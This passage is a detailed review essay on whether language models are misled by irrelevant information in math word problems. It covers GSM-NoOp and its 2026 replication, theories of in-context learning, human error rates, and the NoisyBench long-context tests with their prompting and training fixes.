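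The most complex problems required a model to keep one intermediate result in mind while it worked out another. Matching examples usually helped with the shallower problems, but on the deepest, accuracy approached zero for all five models whatever the prompt. This is consistent with a steeply rising N(k), but also with there being no N(k) at all, because no number of examples would be enough. Opedal and colleagues tested only one number of examples for each type of problem, so they could not distinguish the two.

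Their complex problems also show why it matters whether context is measured by the number of examples or by their length. A problem of depth 2 has five facts and one of depth 3 has ten. If every further level also roughly doubles the number of facts, a prompt with a fixed number of examples grows exponentially longer with depth. At some of the greater depths, the matching examples no longer fit in the prompts of three of the models. MathGAP could generate problems with irrelevant sentences, but the researchers did not test any.

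The benefit of adding many more examples varies by model and task. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and gave models 0 to 512 examples from which to infer the new rule. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano improved steadily up to about 32 examples and then leveled off, while the two smallest Qwen models learned nothing from the examples. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), performance on tasks with long, open-ended answers tended to keep improving up to 128 examples. On GSM-IC, however, four longer examples worked slightly worse than one for problems with more than two steps.

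*MatheMagic* also complicates any claim about context in general, because its results depended on the kind of context given. When the prompt stated the altered rule, Qwen2.5-72B scored 81.7 percent with no examples. The paper reports that stating the rule beat giving 512 examples by at least 30 points. If distractors are similar, the number of examples a model needs could grow exponentially even when one well-chosen sentence would work as well.

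*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), the study most closely related to distractors, gave Llama-2 models 16 worked examples and varied the share containing irrelevant numbers from a quarter to all. As that share rose, the accuracy of the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models fell noticeably on the simpler of two problem sets. This agrees with the Apple team's finding that examples with distractors did not help, but the study always used 16 examples, so it does not show whether more would help.

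Prompt length limits the number of examples in any case. According to *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), prompts whose examples include written reasoning can typically hold a few hundred examples at most. If a model needed 8 examples for one distractor, and that number doubled with each additional distractor, it would need 512 for seven.

### What theory predicts

Theories of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, mostly point toward slower growth. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, treat the model as an ideal reasoner that starts with a probability for every possible task and updates these probabilities after each example. They prove that, if the examples are enough to tell the tasks apart, then with high probability

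|p(answer | prompt) − p(answer | true task)| ≤ β·e^(−αN)

once the number of examples N is large enough, where α and β are positive constants. The left side is the gap between the model's prediction and that of a model that knows the task. The bound shrinks exponentially as examples are added, as the slip rate does in the first row of the table above.

Suppose again that there are ten kinds of distractor and the model doesn't know which to ignore. There are 1,024 possible rules, and only one is correct. If all the rules are equally probable at first, and each example halves the odds of every wrong rule against the correct one, the probability of the correct rule passes 95 percent after 15 examples. With 20 kinds of distractor there are more than a million rules, but on the same assumptions the model needs 25 examples. The number of examples needed grows linearly even though the number of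 rules grows exponentially, because each example counts against many wrong rules at once.

Exponential growth returns if examples rarely distinguish the correct rule from its closest rival, because the constant α depends on how different the two are. If an exception applies only when ten independent conditions all hold, and each holds in half of the examples, only about one example in 1,024 would reveal it. An eleventh condition would make that one in 2,048. This is probably the best theoretical case for Farajtabar's claim. But it requires distractions whose irrelevance depends on a rare combination of circumstances, and the three published GSM-NoOp distractors aren't like that. An ideal reasoner should need only one example about the size of fruit to learn that size doesn't affect a count.

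Real models fell well short of this ideal on GSM-NoOp. The theory allows for some shortfall. The bound applies only when N is large enough, and for a real model Tong and colleagues add a second term for imperfect training. More examples do not reduce that term, so if it is large, accuracy levels off below the target however much context is added.

They also identify an exception in which examples may not overcome misleading text. In three-digit addition problems, they replaced every plus sign with a multiplication sign but kept the sums as answers. The wrong sign strongly influenced the model Qwen3-235B-A22B at first, but its influence faded as the number of examples rose toward 50. When the signs were wrong in different ways across examples, their influence grew instead. This suggests that varied misleading material is harder to learn from than uniform material, though the parallel with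 GSM-NoOp's assorted clauses is loose because a distractor is not a wrong instruction.

Two other results in the paper concern irrelevant text. The first is that adding m blank padding tokens to a prompt changes the output of the model's attention by at most an amount proportional to m·e^(−Δ), where Δ is the gap between the attention score of an important token and the highest score of any padding token. If m rises from 10 to 1,000, Δ has to increase by only about 4.6 to keep the bound the same. So even a huge amount of irrelevant text could have little effect, as long as it attracts little attention. But a good distractor attracts a lot of attention. For the remark about five small kiwis, Δ may be close to zero or even negative, which would make the bound too large to be useful.

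The other result is an experiment on whether models can ignore irrelevant steps in a chain of thought. Tong and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on addition problems mixed with passages of Shakespeare, which made up 0, 20 or 50 percent of the material. The model still added well, with only a slight loss of accuracy at the higher proportions. They take this as evidence that models can learn to ignore irrelevant steps. This is weak evidence, because Shakespeare looks nothing like an addition problem and the passages were in the training data rather than among the steps of a worked solution.

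### The missing measurement

Measuring N(k) for distractors requires varying the number of distractors and the number of examples together. Each of the closest studies varied only one of these, or neither.

| Study | What made the problems harder | Worked examples | Distractors in the test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzadeh and colleagues, GSM-P1 to GSM-P2 | A second relevant clause | Same number, different source | No |
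| Yang and colleagues | 1 to 15 distractors, 2 to 5 steps | Always 5 | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues, repeated attempts | More operations | Not varied | No |
| Opedal and colleagues | Deeper and wider solutions | None, or a fixed 5 or 12 | No |
| *MatheMagic* | Not varied in the test of example numbers | 0 to 512 | No |

The experiment would not be difficult. A program like the one behind GSM-DC could generate problems with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 distractors, and each model would be tested with 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 examples in the prompt. With 200 problems for each of the 60 combinations, each model would answer 12,000 questions. For comparison, the Apple team's main tests used 5,000 problems per benchmark for each of 25 models.

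*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) designs its distractors well. The sets are nested, so a problem with 20 items contains all the items of the 10-item version, and the important item stays in the same position. It also varies the similarity of the distractors separately from their number. An experiment on N(k) would need to do the same, because ten remarks about the weather and ten about the size of the fruit are not equally complex.

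The problems without distractors would show how much of any gain came from general improvement and not from handling distractors better. Some of the added clauses should affect the answer, to catch models that ignore everything unusual. The researchers would repeat the test with a general warning, a list of rules and a filtering prompt in place of the examples to find the shortest context that works.

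The experiment has to cover a wide range of k to distinguish linear from exponential growth. If a model needs four examples for one distractor and eight for two, the requirement could be growing by four each time or doubling each time. With four distractors, it would need 16 examples under linear growth and 32 under doubling, a difference that noisy results might hide. With eight distractors, the numbers would be 32 and 512, and with sixteen, 64 and 131,072. If accuracy stopped improving before it reached the target, the experiment would show that examples cannot fix the problem, which is a stronger conclusion than Farajtabar's. If the general warning worked equally well at every k, the number of examples would hardly matter to someone who only wanted the right answer.

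## Were the failures mistakes, and do current models still make them?

Some answers that GSM-NoOp counts as wrong follow from a sensible reading of the question. In a 2026 replication, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared after a language model removed every distractor it classified as something a reader might consider relevant. But the model also removed some distractors that are fairly clearly irrelevant, so it is still unclear how many of the original failures were reasonable. The newer models in that test had little trouble with the remaining distractors. The leading models of late 2026 still get some easy questions wrong, but most of these errors involve pictures, and a warning about irrelevant information would probably not prevent them.

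### Why mention the small kiwis?

People normally assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning something. The philosopher Paul Grice made this one of his maxims of cooperative conversation, which *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) states as "Be relevant in your utterance." Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later argued that listeners presume a message is worth the effort of processing. Someone who trusts whoever wrote the kiwi problem might therefore conclude that the five small kiwis are mentioned for a purpose, and in a school problem the obvious purpose is to subtract them.

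The Apple team's prompt made this assumption more reasonable because its worked examples came from GSM8K, where solving a problem usually requires every number, and it didn't warn that some information might be irrelevant.

The objection fits some of the three published problems better than others. In the café problem, the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The "if" makes the donation part of the question, so a reader could think the question is about the food the buyer keeps. One of the printed responses follows this reading and calculates the "effective cost of what you're actually keeping." The right answer under this reading is $39.

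The eraser problem isn't ambiguous in this way. As Mirzadeh and colleagues point out, it gives current prices and asks what Liam should pay now. o1-preview's answer, $261.90, is therefore wrong.

The kiwi problem falls somewhere between these two. A reader may suspect that the small kiwis shouldn't count, but the answer is 190 unless the reader assumes something that isn't in the problem, such as that Oliver threw the small ones away.

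The objection is also weak against the earlier GSM-IC results. Shi and colleagues reworded questions in which the added sentence had caused ambiguity, and some of their distractors, such as a stranger's shoe size, were irrelevant on any sensible reading. Even so, code-davinci-002 lost 22.6 points. So at least some older models did make real mistakes when given irrelevant information, and the doubt mainly concerns GSM-NoOp.

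### The 2026 replication

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested the objection in March 2026. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the replication needed new distractors:

1. The researchers took 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, ten versions of each of the 100 templates.
2. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's leading model, added to each question a plausible statement with a number that was not supposed to change the answer. It had Apple's three published problems as a guide. After the researchers dropped malformed results, 945 questions remained.
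3. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately labeled each distractor as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant.
4. The main analysis kept only the 117 questions whose distractors GPT-5.5 considered truly irrelevant. The researchers relied on GPT-5.5 because Opus had written the distractors and might not notice their ambiguities.

The table gives some of GPT-5.5's decisions.

| Distractor | Decision | Reason |
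|---|---|---|
| A store takes 15 percent off orders of at least 50 anchors | Kept | The order is too small to qualify |
| Luis took three days of unpaid leave in February | Kept | The question is about a later period |
| Four of the boys have sisters among the girls | Kept | Family ties don't change a count |
| Officials later ruled that three of Qasim's baskets were worth two points, not three | Rejected | His total may change |
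| The items cost €12 each in a sale last month | Rejected | Either price might apply |
| The same bags held 8 kilograms each last season | Rejected | Either weight might apply |

The researchers then tested GPT-4o, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with the standard eight GSM8K examples. On the 945 unaudited questions, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study, where GPT-4o lost 31.8 points. On the 117 audited questions, it fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

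The replication concludes that the models made a reasonable inference, since a questioner who mentions that some apricots are unusually small presumably wants the solver to take that into account. It also describes the Apple results as valid for the models of 2024 but out of date. These two conclusions are hard to reconcile. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and it also had no measurable drop on the audited questions, so progress since 2024 can't have removed the drop. Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, still lost accuracy on the unaudited questions.

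That last result is the best evidence for the objection. A model that can solve far harder mathematics should have made fewer errors if weak reasoning caused them, but it might well interpret an ambiguous question the same way a weaker model does.

### Did the audit remove ambiguity or difficulty?

GPT-5.5 was right to reject the distractor about Qasim's baskets. If three baskets were worth two points each instead of three, his total falls by three and the answer key is wrong. Scoring that marks a model down for noticing this measures the wrong thing.

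The sale price and the weight of last season's bags are harder to call ambiguous. A customer who asks what something costs does not usually expect to pay last month's price. These distractors resemble the plainly irrelevant inflation clause in the eraser problem. GPT-5.5 also kept a similar fact about the past, the remark about Luis's leave in February.

This points to a circularity in the method. Suppose that 200 of the 945 distractors would mislead almost no careful person but do confuse language models. If the auditing model shares that confusion, it might label them ambiguous. The audit would then remove the questions that show the weakness, and accuracy on the rest would look fine. The replication treats the close match between the audit labels and the models' errors as evidence that the models respond sensibly to a distractor's content. But the same match would appear if the same distractors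 confused both the auditor and the tested models.

The two auditors did not agree well. GPT-5.5 kept 12 percent of the distractors and Opus kept 36 percent. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If kappa was calculated on the choice to keep or reject, the auditors made the same choice for about 73 percent of the distractors, compared with 61 percent expected by chance. Opus would then have kept about nine in ten of the distractors that GPT-5.5 kept, which would mean they disagreed mostly about how strict to be.

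The drop was also indistinguishable from zero on the roughly 340 questions that Opus kept, so the replication's result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's strictness. But Opus's labels are even less independent, because Opus wrote these distractors and was one of the models tested.

The audited sample is also small, at 117 questions. For a model that answers 95 percent of questions correctly, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, and larger if several questions come from the same template. A sample this size is enough to rule out a drop of 30 points but not one of 5.

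Researchers could mostly settle whether the failures were mistakes by having several people solve each of the 945 questions and keeping only those where nearly everyone ignored the distractor. Any remaining drop in models' accuracy would reflect real mistakes. Nobody appears to have published such a test for GSM-NoOp or its imitations.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, did use people to check a different set of questions, which Google researchers wrote to be easy for humans and hard for models. Four people tried the first question in each group of related questions, and the researchers dropped the group if fewer than three succeeded. An audit then removed 115 of the 251 remaining groups (46 percent) because of ambiguity, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task, even though the questions were meant to be simple.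 GSM-NoOp probably has similar problems, since Apple describes no check of this kind on the added clauses.

Adding a warning to the prompt would be another simple test. If models subtract the small kiwis only because they assume that every remark matters, telling them that some remarks may not matter should prevent most of these errors. Results on older models don't support this explanation, since a warning helped only a little on GSM-IC and usually lowered accuracy on GSMIR. When a prompt asked GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k about the distractors that had misled it, the model also recognized most of them as irrelevant, so it evidently hadn't thought they mattered. But nobody seems to have tried a warning on the replication's 945 questions, where ambiguity is a more plausible cause.

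### Writing a distractor that nobody can misread

Most large sets of distractors now come from language models, which makes it important that the added text really leaves the answer unchanged. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), for example, states this requirement in the prompt that generates its distracting documents. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, built a longer procedure around it. GPT-3.5-turbo adds a condition to a GSM8K problem, and further prompts check four things:

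- whether the condition adds a number or a relationship between quantities
- whether it makes the problem harder
- whether it fits the story
- whether it leaves the solution alone and avoids other faults, such as unclear pronouns

If a condition fails a check, the model receives an explanation and tries again.

An added condition can easily change a problem's answer, as one rejected condition did. In the original problem, Betty needs $100 for a wallet and has half of it. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give twice as much, so she still needs $5. The model added that her grandparents later gave her another $2 for good grades, so she would need only $3. If that condition had stayed in, a tested model that answered $3 would have been marked wrong.

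The checks can also go wrong. In another rejected problem, Lily sells lottery tickets and each buyer pays a 10 percent service fee. The explanation for the rejection mentions a three-digit serial number that isn't in the printed problem. It also calls the condition irrelevant but distracting, which is what it was meant to be. Yang, Li and colleagues report no human check of the finished problems. Llama2-7B's accuracy fell 21.76 points, from 62.00 percent on GSM8K to 40.24 percent on their version, but without such a check, it's unclear how much of the drop reflects real mistakes.

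Their rules also make ambiguity more likely. A condition has to seem related to the story, and it cannot include a hint such as "but he doesn't buy any," which a careful writer would add to prevent a misunderstanding. Without the hint, the distractor is harder to dismiss, and the question may also be harder to understand.

The best of the generated problems avoid this difficulty. In one, Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 slices each, and an added detail is that a medium pizza has 12 slices. The question is how many slices he eats if he finishes all the large and small pizzas. The 12 is tempting because it is also a slice count, but the question covers only the large and small pizzas, so the answer is 32 + 16 = 48. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with a stricter approach, adding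 premises about entities unconnected to those in the original puzzle. Distractors like these are easier to defend as irrelevant than GSM-NoOp's, though unrelated entities are probably also less tempting.

### People also use numbers they don't need

Schoolchildren make errors much like the one in the kiwi problem. According to *Word problems*, a review of what makes such problems difficult, irrelevant information lowers students' accuracy because they believe they should use every number. The ambiguity objection attributes the same assumption to language models.

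This comparison can explain the models' mistakes, but it doesn't make their answers correct. A student who has met hundreds of problems in which every number mattered has good reason to expect the next one to be similar. Teachers still mark the answer wrong, because the question was how many kiwis there are. The objection succeeds only if the text of a problem can be read in a second way, as it can in the café problem.

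The comparison does more to weaken the Apple team's conclusion. *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* tested whether experienced pupils in grades three to six solve word problems superficially, by relying on mental schemas for typical school problems. This is close to what Mirzadeh and colleagues call pattern matching. If children who can reason also take such shortcuts, finding the shortcut in a model does not show that the model can't reason.

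*Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults* discusses a problem in which Bill has 20 marbles, five more than John, and the question is how many John has. The answer is 15, but the word "more" suggests addition, and experiments indicate that even adults must suppress a similar habit, the urge to add. Every fact in this problem is needed, though, and only the wording is misleading. People also differ in how well they suppress unneeded material. *Inhibitory control and academic achievement* cites research in which children who were poor at solving problems remembered less of the critical information and more of what they were supposed to ignore.

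None of this gives a human error rate for problems like GSM-NoOp, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o's 63.1 percent was worse than a typical twelve-year-old's score, or by how much.

Kelly and colleagues give a rough idea of how often adults make mistakes on other easy questions. Their raters worked at their own pace with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, but no calculator. They correctly answered 80.3 percent of the candidate questions and 90.8 percent of those that passed the checks. The reviewer attributed all 50 errors on the questions that passed to the raters. Raters also accepted misleading premises in some candidate questions. When asked about an event that never happened, three of four raters named a real treaty.

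### Do the statistical criticisms apply to distractors?

Other critics have focused on a different claim in the Apple paper, that models do worse when only the names and numbers in a problem change. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, compared each model's score on the 100 original questions with its score on GSM-Symbolic. For 21 of the 25 models, the difference was not statistically significant. Three models did significantly worse on GSM-Symbolic and one did significantly better. When they analyzed groups of seven models together, they found weak evidence of an overall decline.

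They also disputed that the variation between sets of 100 questions was surprising. If a model has the same probability p of solving each question, and its answers are independent, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100 × p × (1 − p)). For Llama-3-8B, which solved 74.6 percent, that is about 4.4 points, and the Apple team measured 2.9. For GPT-4o, it is 2.2 points, and the team measured 1.9. Both models' scores varied less than the formula gives, probably because versions of the same question tend to be similarly hard.

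GSM-Symbolic may also require harder arithmetic. In the original problem about Sophie's nephew, there are 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls. The GSM-Symbolic template requires a total between 100 and 500 and at least 85 balls, so it can't reproduce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often Phi-3.5-mini adds numbers of various sizes correctly, and estimated that it would get all three operations in the toy problem right 86.6 percent of the time with smaller numbers and 82.1 percent with GSM-Symbolic's. That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points the model lost between the two sets, though one template may not represent the other 99. For Llama-3-8B, the estimated gap was only 0.8 points.

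Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in an appendix to the later version of their paper, rejecting the idea that a solver has a fixed chance of success on each question. Their example is a grade-school student who takes a test with ten grade-school and ten high-school questions. The student gets every grade-school question right and every high-school question wrong, and so would score 50 percent every time. Treating each answer as a coin flip would predict the same average, but also variation that doesn't occur. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem should likewise solve it whatever the characters' names are. Gemma-2-9B did not do so consistently when only the names changed.

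In their reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, and that they should have stated their own assumptions more clearly. Their standard is also very demanding, since they expect people to make almost no slips on basic arithmetic with a scratchpad. The raters in *Humanity's First Exam* got about one in ten easy questions wrong. Those questions were more varied than GSM8K's, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that occasional inconsistency is poor evidence against understanding.

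Długosz and colleagues found significant changes in eight of 20 models, but even that count may be too high because it isn't corrected for running 20 tests. At the usual threshold, about one in 20 tests will appear significant when there is no real effect. The researchers also confirmed that numbers in GSM-Symbolic tend to be larger than in the original questions. After they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

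For five of the eight, the change also lost significance under all four alternative prompt formats, two in ordinary language and two that asked for Python code. But a change can lose significance without the model improving. With the two ordinary-language formats, Llama-3-8B became much less accurate and often gave no answer. Długosz and colleagues suggest that it struggled to follow an unfamiliar format and solve a problem at the same time.

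Their study left out the distractor questions, so it doesn't test the GSM-NoOp results. It also covered only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ivanova and colleagues did examine GSM-NoOp and agreed with Apple that all 25 models did significantly worse on it than on the original questions. They considered these the most interesting results in the paper and suggested telling models that "not all information might be relevant," which is the fix the Apple team had not tried. The statistical criticism therefore weakens the claim about names and numbers but not the finding that models do worse on GSM-NoOp, where the serious challenge is ambiguity.

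### What current models still get wrong

Recent distractor tests show that models can still fail, but these tests differ from GSM-NoOp in important ways. *DAGGER* (2026) added distractors to math problems in a low-resource language, one with relatively little training text. Reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points and used about five times as many tokens as ordinary models. The most accurate model was Qwen 3-8B, which is far smaller than the leading models, and the language may have added to the difficulty.

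*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) added irrelevant cues to images. Models trained to reason mentioned these cues more often than the models they were built from. When the reasoning models failed, they had often treated a cue as evidence and used it to reach their answer. Longer reasoning can evidently make a distraction more harmful if the model accepts it early.

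Of these recent tests, *Humanity's First Exam* gives the widest view of leading models, although it is not a distractor test. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions in a group test the same skill with different details. Kelly and colleagues gave each question to 18 models six times. They measured consistency by estimating the probability that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. A model that gets 23 of its 24 attempts at a group right scores only one third for that group, because four tries picked at random from the six at the missed question have a one-in-three chance of leaving out the error.

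The table gives the results for the five models with the highest consistency scores. The last two columns are also consistency scores.

| Model | Right on a single try | Consistent | Consistent, math and symbols | Consistent, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 92.5 | 73.9 |
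| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |

These models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when Kelly and colleagues required consistency. They probably do better in everyday use, since every benchmark question had misled at least one earlier model while the researchers were writing it.

Across all 18 models, 73 percent of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as miscounting coffee mugs or misjudging where an arrow points. In only 8 percent, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle, overlooking a changed detail. These errors are the most like those on GSM-NoOp, and they resemble the pattern matching that Mirzadeh and colleagues described. They still occur in 2026, but they are a small share of a small number of wrong answers.

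Kelly and colleagues used no system prompt and tested no prompting fix, but their results suggest where one could help. Extra reasoning helped much more on text than on vision. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on math and symbols, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision. For many text problems, then, a user may gain more from changing the reasoning setting than from rewording the prompt. Neither change is likely to help much when a model miscounts objects in a picture.

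Repeated attempts would not help the best model either. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on a single try 97.8 percent of the time, and at least once in four tries on 97.9 percent of questions. Its few failures therefore recur on the same questions, and self-consistency can't correct an answer that is wrong nearly every time. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group, it usually failed on just one of the four questions. This doesn't show that rewording would help, because the other three questions have different details and often a different picture, so a user can't switch to one of them to get the answer to the original question.

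## Do the fixes survive long, noisy contexts, and does training do better?

A distractor in a school problem is usually one sentence, but an AI assistant may have to read search results, old conversations and the output of other programs, much of which may be irrelevant. The broadest test on such material included only one prompting method, which made little difference to most average scores. Three systems that automatically rewrite or store context did little better. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, helped two small models considerably but raised a larger one's score by only about two points.

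### From one sentence to thousands of words

Seongyun Lee and colleagues built this test, NoisyBench, for *Lost in the Noise* by adding distracting text to 11 existing tests. Three cover question answering from retrieved documents, and three cover reasoning, including AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Another three cover self-awareness, attitudes to being shut down, and social stereotypes. In the other two tests, the model uses software tools to serve airline or retail customers.

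Each of the 2,766 questions appears alone and with three kinds of distractor: random documents, random chats between other people and an AI, and lookalike text, which resembles the question but should not help answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, wrote the lookalike text for most of the tests. Except in AIME, most distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens, or very roughly 9,000 words.

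The table gives the average scores of five of the seven models.

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Lookalike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

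Gemini's drop from 77.8 to 48.0 was very uneven across tasks. Its score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on one set of questions about retrieved documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on AIME. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lost 3 points on AIME, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 lost about 35. So two of the stronger models of 2025 handled irrelevant text around a math problem fairly well, although AIME's distractors were shorter than those in the other tasks.

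Some of the lookalike text may have changed the right answer. In one question, two parents, Noor and Miguel, refused to sign a permission slip, and the model has to say which one strictly obeys their husband. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. With the lookalike text added, a model leaned toward Noor in its written reasoning, citing a passage in which she listens to her husband and accepts his view. If the text did include such a passage, the model had some evidence for its answer. The researchers had used a language model to check the lookalike text for problems like this, and they removed only 2.7 percent of the questions.

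It is harder to blame random documents in this way. In another example, a lawyer and a bartender discuss how they got their jobs, and the question is who did well in high school. A model correctly answered that it could not tell when there were no distractors, but with unrelated documents added, it relied on a stereotype and chose the lawyer.

### How one score produced a 128 percent gain

The averages in NoisyBench are harmonic means, which the researchers calculated by dividing 11 by the sum of the reciprocals of the 11 scores. A single very low score pulls a harmonic mean down sharply. For scores of 99 and 1, the ordinary average is 50 but the harmonic mean is about 2.

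Using the harmonic mean makes the paper's headline drop of "up to 80%" much larger than it would be with an ordinary average. The drop comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest of the seven models, whose harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with lookalike text. Its ordinary average fell 45 percent, from 48.5 to 26.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmonic mean fell 38 percent, and its ordinary average fell 29 percent.

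The two customer-service tests tend to produce the lowest scores, partly because they require a model to succeed on every one of several attempts, while the other tests require only one success. Since the harmonic mean is most sensitive to low scores, these two tests tend to influence it most.

Lee and colleagues tried to improve three models' scores with Corpus-in-Context prompting, a format designed to help a model find and use the right passages in a large collection of text. It raised the average score in five of the nine combinations of model and distractor type and lowered it in four. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the three models, the average changed by +0.1 percent with random documents, −1.6 percent with random chats and +1.6 percent with lookalike text.

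One of the five increases was 128 percent, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with lookalike text. The harmonic mean rose from 6.3 to 14.4, mainly because the retail test score rose from 0.8 to 3.5. If that score had stayed at 0.8, the harmonic mean would have been only 6.4. The ordinary average also rose by 6.4 points, but that gain came entirely from the tests of self-awareness and attitudes to shutdown, and the other nine scores fell slightly in total.

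The AIME results are the closest to the word problems that started the dispute. The prompt lowered scores in eight of the nine comparisons and did not improve the other. With random chats added to the problems, it lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score from 30.8 to 13.3. The prompt's format may be wrong for the task, since it encourages a model to look for a useful passage and the added text contains none.

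Lee and colleagues tested only one format, which is too little to support their broad conclusion that prompting fails to make models robust to noise. They did not test a warning that some of the text may be irrelevant, or the kind of filtering prompt that had recovered most of the loss on short problems.

The prompts already put the question after the distractors, an easy choice that probably helps. When a random chat came after the question instead, models tended to respond to the last message in the chat.

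### Letting a model manage the context

Context engineering goes further than rewording a prompt. It uses automatic methods to select, rewrite or store what a model reads. Lee and colleagues tested three such methods, with Gemini 3 doing the rewriting in each:

- GEPA repeatedly revises the prompt after reviewing how the model did. It started from the Corpus-in-Context prompt.
- Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps notes from earlier problems and adds to them. The notes were empty at the start.
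- ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) builds a structured "playbook" of advice, which could be up to 80,000 tokens long.

None of the three methods noticeably improved performance. They removed only part of the noise and sometimes discarded information the task required, the same mistake that filtering prompts occasionally made on word problems. Lee and colleagues also point out that these methods depend on a language model, which the noise can also mislead.

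This result counts against the idea that more guidance will solve the problem. A playbook of tens of thousands of tokens has room for advice on many kinds of distraction, yet it helped little. However, ACE went through its training problems only once, and the paper reports the results of all three methods in a chart, without the task-by-task scores it gives for prompting.

A setup that let models plan in several steps and use a retriever and a calculator improved their scores on clean questions, but with distractors they did worse than without it. Lee and colleagues think that such systems rely on whatever a tool returns, and that an early mistake carries over into later steps.

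### Training a model to find the useful passage

Lee and colleagues built a separate set of questions, NoisyInstruct, to train models to handle noise. Its prompts contain a distractor, a hint, both, or neither. A hint is background information that helps with the question without revealing the answer. They used the set in three ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate finished answers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it writes three answers to each question, a judge model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The third method, RARE (Rationale-Aware Reward), adds a second reward for copying or paraphrasing the useful information between two markers in the reasoning. The model gets this reward only if the judge model rates the marked text as matching the hint, so reaching the right answer by luck or from memory is not enough.

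The table shows ordinary averages with lookalike text, calculated from the 11 scores that the paper reports for each case.

| Fix | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 26.8 | 50.3 |
| Corpus-in-Context prompt | 35.5 | 33.2 | 50.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.2 | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 40.8 | 39.7 | 50.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with RARE | 42.9 | 42.4 | 52.7 |

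RARE gave the best average for all three models, but most of the gain for the two smaller models came from ordinary reinforcement learning. The extra reward added between two and three points. Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 2.4 points from all of the training together.

Supervised fine-tuning badly hurt the two Qwen models, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models forgetting earlier skills. Its effect on the DeepSeek model depends on the choice of average. With random documents, the harmonic mean fell by 23 percent, but the ordinary average rose from 36.2 to 41.3. The harmonic mean fell because it gives heavy weight to low scores, and the retail score dropped from 1.7 to 1.1.

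The paper's largest reported gain for a Qwen model is probably an error. The paper gives Qwen3-4B an average of 55.5 with RARE and random documents, 55 percent higher than without any fix. The harmonic mean of the 11 scores in that row is 44.6, a 25 percent improvement. A harmonic mean cannot exceed the ordinary average, which is 51.0 for these scores, so 55.5 cannot be right unless one of the scores is wrong.

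The models' scores without any fix are also uncertain. Qwen3-30B-A3B has an ordinary average of 40.5 with lookalike text in the main results, but 50.3 without any fix in the comparison of fixes. That difference is about four times its gain from RARE. Qwen3-4B differs in the other direction, with 40.3 in the main results and 34.4 in the comparison.

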